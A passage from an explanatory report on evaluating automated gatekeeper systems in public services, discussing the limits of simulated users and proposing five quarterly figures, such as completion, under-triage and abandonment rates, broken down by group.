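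Better simulations may be possible. *Back in Style* (2026) defines a simulated user by how often they use particular features of speech, and most of the models tested kept to the intended style better with this definition than with a plain description. But a simulated user who sounds like someone with limited English may not give up when that person would. *PersonaEval* (2026), which describes another tool, lists a more rigorous comparison of its simulated users with real ones as future work.

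Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare systems broadly, then having people do a smaller set of tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. For a gatekeeper, the people doing those tasks should include some with slurred speech, limited English or little experience of computers, even if they are harder to recruit. The study's participants were mostly English-speaking Americans who had signed up for online research.

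### The smallest useful set of figures

A service could publish five figures each quarter for every group large enough to report, with a separate column for people whose group it doesn't know.

| Figure | How to get it |
|---|---|
| People who needed the service, as a range | Patient list, survey or list of people due for renewal |
| People who started and people who finished | Call and chat logs, counting each person once |
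| People who got what they needed within 28 days, by any route | Appointment or benefit records |
| Share of urgent cases rated as less urgent | Clinicians' review of a random sample, including unfinished conversations |
| Share of people who gave up and got no help, with the share staff couldn't reach | Calls to a random sample |

The last figure has to cover people who dealt only with the machine, unlike the Social Security survey, which covered callers who had spoken to staff. A benefit agency can replace the figure on urgent cases with the share of eligible people the system wrongly turned away. The service should also collect the figures for a few months before the new system starts. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a group that does badly under the new system did any better on the phone.
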